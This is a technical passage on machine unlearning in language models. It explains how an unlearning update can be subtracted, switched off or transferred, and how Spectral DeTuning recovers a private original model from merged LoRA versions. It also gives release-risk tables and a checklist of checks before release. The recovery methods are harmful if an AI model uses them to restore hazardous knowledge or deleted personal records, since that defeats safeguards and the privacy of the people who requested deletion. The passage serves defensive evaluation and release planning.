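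RMU updates should carry over in far fewer cases. For a model fine-tuned from the RMU model, subtracting Δ still gives θ0 + δ, and recovery should work if the fine-tuning change δ also works on the original weights θ0. A related model that never underwent unlearning has no suppression to undo, and subtracting Δ would push its activations away from a random vector.

Subtracting one RMU update should not undo a different one either. Suppose a hidden state is (1, 0, 0) before unlearning, and two developers push it to (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). Subtracting the first developer's shift from the second developer's model gives (1, −6, 6). This restores the useful first coordinate, but that coordinate is only 0.12 of the state's length, and the state now contains two random pushes instead of one. If both developers had used the same random vector, the shifts would have cancelled.

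Reversing refusal training might make a related model give answers that it knows but withholds. The reversal could supply facts that the model lacks only if the training used the true answers, as DPO does.

If exact retraining fine-tuned the unlearned model from the same base as the original, the reversed update is approximately the part of fine-tuning specific to the forget set, and it should transfer like any other fine-tuning update. If the developer retrained from new random weights, the two models' neurons don't correspond. Subtracting Δ from θu still gives θ0 exactly, but subtracting it from a fine-tuned model with weights θu + δ gives θ0 + δ, where δ follows the neuron order of θu, not θ0. Reversal then works for the unlearned model but probably not for models fine-tuned from it.

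### When the adapter file is not the update

An adapter file does not always contain Δ. The method in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* starts its LoRA adapter at a nonzero value B\*A\* and subtracts the same amount from the base weights, so that the model behaves as before. If the trained adapter is BA, the unlearning update is

Δ = BA − B\*A\*

If a weight is 0.50 and its adapter starts at 0.20, the base weight becomes 0.30. If training then changes the adapter to 0.17, the complete weight is 0.47 and the update is −0.03. Reversing that update in a related model would add 0.03 to the corresponding weight. Subtracting the adapter file would instead lower the weight by 0.17, a change more than five times too large and in the wrong direction. Removing the adapter from its own base would leave 0.30, not the original 0.50.

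*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead uses an adapter that multiplies activations by a matrix U. U starts as the identity, which leaves the model unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the original model. The equivalent weight change is a product of U − I and a neighbouring weight matrix, so the same adapter would change a second model's weights differently. Reversing the adapter there would therefore differ from subtracting the first model's Δ.

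## What to publish: merged models, adapters, weight differences or both checkpoints

Before releasing an unlearned model, a developer needs to know whether outsiders already have the original. If they do, publishing the unlearned model, the update or both gives them the same information, because they can use the original to compute either one from the other. Reversing the update only gives them back the original. The remaining risk is that the release leaks more than the original already did, through extrapolation, reconstruction of records or transfer to related models.

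If the original is private, the form of the release matters much more.

| Release | Does it reveal the private original? | Can the update add leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model alone, with any adapter merged in | Not from a single release | No, because outsiders can't compute Δ |
| Original model plus a separate adapter | Yes, the download includes it | Yes |
| Unlearned model plus a difference file | Yes, by subtraction | Yes |
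| Both checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Difference file alone | No | Possibly, through reconstruction or transfer |

Wu and colleagues' tests on news articles give a rough idea of how much each kind of exposure matters. With Llama2-7B, revealing the original raised the share of removed passages that an attacker could complete exactly by 37.1 percentage points, and having both models added another 5.4. With the smaller Phi-1.5, which had memorised less, the increases were 9.7 and 12.3 points. For a developer with a private original, revealing it is the main risk, but the update can do as much harm when the original has only partly memorised the text.

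Even when the original model is public, any extra information the update leaks matters more for private records than for hazardous knowledge, because the update can reveal who asked for deletion.

### An unlearning adapter works as a switch

Setting a LoRA adapter to zero restores the original layer's output. Bronec and Helcl (2025) relied on this in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, when they entered a competition to make OLMo, an open language model, forget a set of documents. The documents included invented biographies with phone numbers and home addresses.

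Bronec and Helcl trained the adapter with NPO and added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The penalty requires the original's probability for every possible next token at every position, which is too much to compute and store in advance. Developers would normally keep a second copy of the model in memory for this, but Bronec and Helcl ran each batch twice, once with the adapter on and once with it off to get the original's predictions.

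Anyone who receives the model with a separate adapter can also switch the adapter off. In Bronec and Helcl's 7-billion-parameter version, each adapted matrix has 16.8 million weights, and its adapter has only about 41,000. Users might have an innocent reason to switch it off, because in the setting with the best combined score for forgetting and retention, the adapter lowered MMLU from 0.510 to 0.449. Switching it off would restore that loss, but also the biographies. Bronec and Helcl point out that a developer can merge the adapter into the weights after training, which leaves no separate adapter to switch off.

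Finn Carter's *TRACE*, a method for erasing concepts from image generators, is unrelated to the text-recovery attack of the same name. It trains one adapter for each unwanted object, face or style, so an operator can turn a concept back on by zeroing its adapter. This is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not for one that gives users the files.

Switching off Carter's adapters does not quite restore the original, because he first edits the base model. Let e_w be the numerical representation of the unwanted word and e_u that of a neutral one. For each matrix W that reads the prompt in the attention layers, he adds

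(We_u − We_w)e_wᵀ / ‖e_w‖²

Multiplying the edited matrix by e_w gives We_u, so the model treats "cat" like the neutral word. Carter weakens this edit slightly to avoid overcorrecting. The edit alone often makes the model ignore the word in simple prompts, but the word can still affect the output in complex ones, which the adapter handles. If a developer published this base model and its adapters separately, users who switched the adapters off would get a partly edited model. For his comparisons, Carter merged the adapters into the weights.

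### Several merged models can reveal their shared original

Merging is less secure when a developer releases several models built on the same private original. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered such an original from its merged LoRA versions alone, using a method called Spectral DeTuning.

A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose three people start with the same matrix and each changes a different row. Every row is identical in at least two of the three versions, so a majority vote on each row recovers the original matrix. With only two versions, nobody could tell which version of a changed row was the original. LoRA usually changes every entry, so voting on entries won't work. But each change has low rank, which makes it possible to separate the changes from the matrix the versions share.

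For merged matrices W1, …, Wn, the method looks for a shared matrix W and low-rank changes M1, …, Mn that minimise

‖W1 − (W + M1)‖² + … + ‖Wn − (W + Mn)‖²

The method first estimates the original weight matrix W as the average of the merged matrices Wi. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the best low-rank approximation to each difference Wi − W. Subtracting these approximations from the merged matrices and averaging the results gives a better estimate of W. The method repeats these two steps until the estimate stops changing. It needs no training data and never runs the model. Recovering a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

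The table gives the typical squared error per weight, averaged across layers on a logarithmic scale.

| Original | Merged versions used | Error of one version | Error of their plain average | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 5 | 10^−4.6 | 10^−5.2 | 10^−15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 10^−6.9 | 10^−7.5 | 10^−17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, versions trained to follow instructions | 12 | 10^−8.7 | 10^−9.3 | 10^−16.5 |
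| Mistral 7B, versions also trained on human preferences | 8 | 10^−9.9 | 10^−10.8 | 10^−22.1 |

The recovered Mistral models gave nearly the same responses as the originals. The makers of the Stable Diffusion versions had uploaded them independently to a public marketplace, so the attack does not require the makers to cooperate. The attack can also estimate each adapter's rank. It can detect a version built on a different original because the weight difference between that version and the others has full rank.

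Horwitz and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning and alignment, not unlearning. For unlearning, the result should depend on which model the versions share. Suppose a company adapts a private original for legal work, medical work and customer service, and separately unlearns a client's records from it. If the company merges and publishes all four models, the method should recover the original, including the records. If it unlearns the records first and builds the other three from the unlearned model, the method should recover only the unlearned model. A developer who expects to publish many versions should therefore unlearn before building them. This doesn't help with a deletion request that arrives after the versions are public.

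The method works only on LoRA versions, and Horwitz and colleagues consider fully fine-tuned models probably the hardest case. They knew of no defence but suggested, as one possibility, changing the training so that an attacker would need an impractically large number of versions.

### The case for publishing, and its conflict with privacy

Publishing both the original and the unlearned model lets other researchers check whether unlearning worked. Many of the recovery tests described earlier needed both. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released models trained with and without documents on hazardous biology so that others could study what removing the documents changes. They considered the risk low because existing open models of similar size are more capable than theirs. They did not release the documents they had removed.

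Regulators and users may also want proof of deletion, and Tiwary and colleagues argue that the alternatives to comparing the original and unlearned models are weak. Cryptography can show that a developer ran a certain algorithm, but the developer can forge a training history by reordering the data. Tests for whether a language model was trained on a given text are unreliable. Their audit therefore requires both checkpoints, which conflicts with privacy as described earlier.

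They try to resolve this conflict by keeping both models secret and showing users only filtered answers. The original model drafts an answer, and the system rejects it if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. After a rejection, the original generates another answer with the rejected draft's content words blocked.

To test the filter, they measured how well an attacker could distinguish answers about forgotten data from other answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect. Before filtering, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the unlearning method. After filtering, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.15, so the filter mainly helped the methods that had leaked most. On the MUSE news articles, the filter also rejected many permitted answers, and the average score on retained material fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

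Under this arrangement, the provider keeps using the model that learned the record, so anyone who stole that model would have everything the person asked to delete. The audit is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because the extra training that Tiwary and colleagues use to widen the gap between the models could produce a good score through suppression alone.

A developer could instead give both checkpoints to an independent auditor who publishes only the findings. The auditor could run recovery tests as well as compare probabilities, and the public wouldn't get the update. But the public would have to trust the auditor, and other researchers couldn't repeat the work.

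### Ways to leave no useful difference

Adding noise or unrelated data during retraining, or rescaling the weights as WARP does, makes the difference between two models harder to interpret. Developers can sometimes avoid creating an informative difference at all.

#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about hazardous biology before training. A simple program flagged documents with at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then reviewed them to reduce false alarms. The review used about 0.83% of the computation needed for training. Their strictest filter skipped the review and removed every document the program flagged, about 8.4% of the main training set. They saw no loss of ability on subjects outside biology.

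The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not raise their scores on hazardous biology, though it quickly defeated a method that disrupts activations on the subject. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, but think obtaining good training text may be the greater obstacle, since creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000.

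Filtering leaves no unlearning update because there was never an original model with the knowledge. If the developer also publishes an unfiltered twin, as O'Brien and colleagues did for research, this resembles exact retraining, and someone could compare the two models' outputs. The low cost applies only if the developer hasn't trained the model yet. A company that receives a deletion request after training would have to pay for the whole training run again.

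*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains why filtering suits privacy better than hazardous knowledge. If training never uses a dataset, directly or through the choice of filter, the final weights contain no information about that particular sample, which is what a patient wants for their records. The model could still learn similar material quickly later, because other data may have taught it related skills. The paper also found that rescaling some attention weights could make a model slower to learn the excluded subject without changing its outputs or excluding more data.

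*DETER* (2026) therefore combines filtering with active suppression during pretraining. At every model size it tested, the combination was more than twice as resistant to fine-tuning on the removed subject as either filtering alone or RMU.

Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data, and those of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes, so filtering makes recovery harder but not impossible.

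#### Distilling into damaged or fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another's predictions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) begin by using it to show how misleading outputs can be. They took a model that had never seen the forget set and trained an original model to imitate it until the two made almost identical predictions. When they fine-tuned both on the forget set, the original model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same model learned the forget set about as slowly as that model did.

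This suggests a practical method, in which a developer unlearns the material by ordinary means and then distils the result into new weights. To save computation, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θstudent = (1 − α)θu + αβN

Here N is random noise, β is its strength and α controls how much of the old model to discard. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from scratch. In tests on small models, those trained with the strongest setting were about as resistant to relearning as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and training them used 60–80% as much computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

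Performance dropped more noticeably on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The distilled model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained it too little, since the distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original training data.

That test used α = 0.25 and no noise, so the student started at 0.75θu, which equals 0.75θ0 + 0.75Δ. Someone with the original could subtract 0.75θ0 from that and get three quarters of the update. Distillation then adds many other changes, but partial damage by itself doesn't hide Δ. Starting the student from fresh weights should hide Δ much better, and changes in the embedding rows would no longer identify the forget set's words.

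Even if the student starts from fresh weights, it is trained to match the unlearned model's predictions, so someone with the original model may still be able to extrapolate from the original's and the student's outputs.

#### Withdrawing old checkpoints

Removing the original from a public repository takes almost no effort and stops new downloads from that source, but it does not affect existing copies or models built from them. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, concludes that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model. Withdrawal is therefore most useful soon after release, or when few people have downloaded the model.

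| Approach | Reported or likely cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filter data before the first training run | Under 1% of training computation | Hazardous material supplied later, in prompts or through fine-tuning |
| Distil the unlearned model into damaged weights | 60–80% of the cost of retraining at the strongest setting | Comparison of outputs, if outsiders have the original |
| Withdraw the original | Almost nothing | Copies that people have already downloaded |

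### What developers have released

The best-known unlearned models are complete sets of weights whose originals are public. The Center for AI Safety published *Zephyr RMU* under a permissive licence, with a model card that names the original, zephyr-7B-beta, and points to the texts used for unlearning. Anyone can therefore compute the full RMU update by subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones.

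*Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter* (2023), discussed earlier, is a similar Microsoft release of full weights under a research licence. Microsoft describes it as a proof of concept and names the original model, Llama2-7b-chat.

Releases like these add little risk and have been valuable for research. When the Center for AI Safety introduced WMDP, Li and colleagues stated that unlearning removed hazardous knowledge from the model altogether and that jailbreaks could not bring it back. Access to the weights allowed outside researchers to show that much of the knowledge was still there.

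The same openness would be dangerous for private data. shirasko's *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-uranium* belongs to a collection of 67 unlearned checkpoints, and its file name gives the original model, the unlearning method and the topic removed. The description file for OPTML Group's *Reva* is empty, but the repository page still lists its original model and the hazardous-biology texts used to train it. A hospital that named a file after a patient or listed a forget set this way would reveal the deletion request without anyone attacking the model.

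### Guidance on keeping the original

No regulator or safety institute appears to have issued specific guidance on whether developers may keep a model's weights from before unlearning, but general guidance on erasure is partly relevant. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) reported seven recurring problems in how organisations handle deletion requests and made non-binding recommendations on each. In *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*, the law firm Matheson highlights the advice to map where personal data is stored, so that staff know where to search when a request arrives. If a model has memorised personal data, the map should arguably include old checkpoints, backups and adapters.

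The Board has also drafted guidelines on collecting training data from the web, which were open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (Europrivacy). A commentary in the National Law Review criticises reliance on output filters because the data remains in the weights. It contrasts this with a search engine, which can remove a result for one person on request, and others can verify the removal. By this reasoning, a provider that keeps the original model in service behind a filter has not erased the data.

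Safety institutes have contributed more research than rules. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, which recommends combining filtering with other defences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists unlearning that resists tampering as an open problem, partly because existing methods train models against only a narrow range of attacks.

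### Checks before release

A developer can test most of these risks before publishing anything.

1. List every copy of the original, the unlearned model and the update that outsiders have or could get, including old downloads. If they will be able to get any two of the three, treat the third as public.

2. Load the release as a user would, but without any optional adapter, and test it on the forget set. If it performs like the original, the download contains the removed knowledge in usable form.

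3. If several merged LoRA models share a private original, try to reconstruct it from their published weights. The developer can compare the result with the real original, so this test gives a clear answer.

4. Measure how much of the forget set the original reveals alone, then how much the two models reveal together. Test a range of extrapolation strengths, in both outputs and weights.

5. Fine-tune the unlearned model on harmless text and test it again. Written answers should supplement multiple-choice scores, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

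6. Remove training files that users don't need. A saved AdamW state contains running averages of recent gradients, which after an unlearning run may include gradients from the forget set. File names, dataset lists and the repository's history can also identify what the developer removed.

7. Decide who may keep the original, for what purpose and for how long. If an auditor needs it as evidence, store it separately from the public model and set a date for deleting it.
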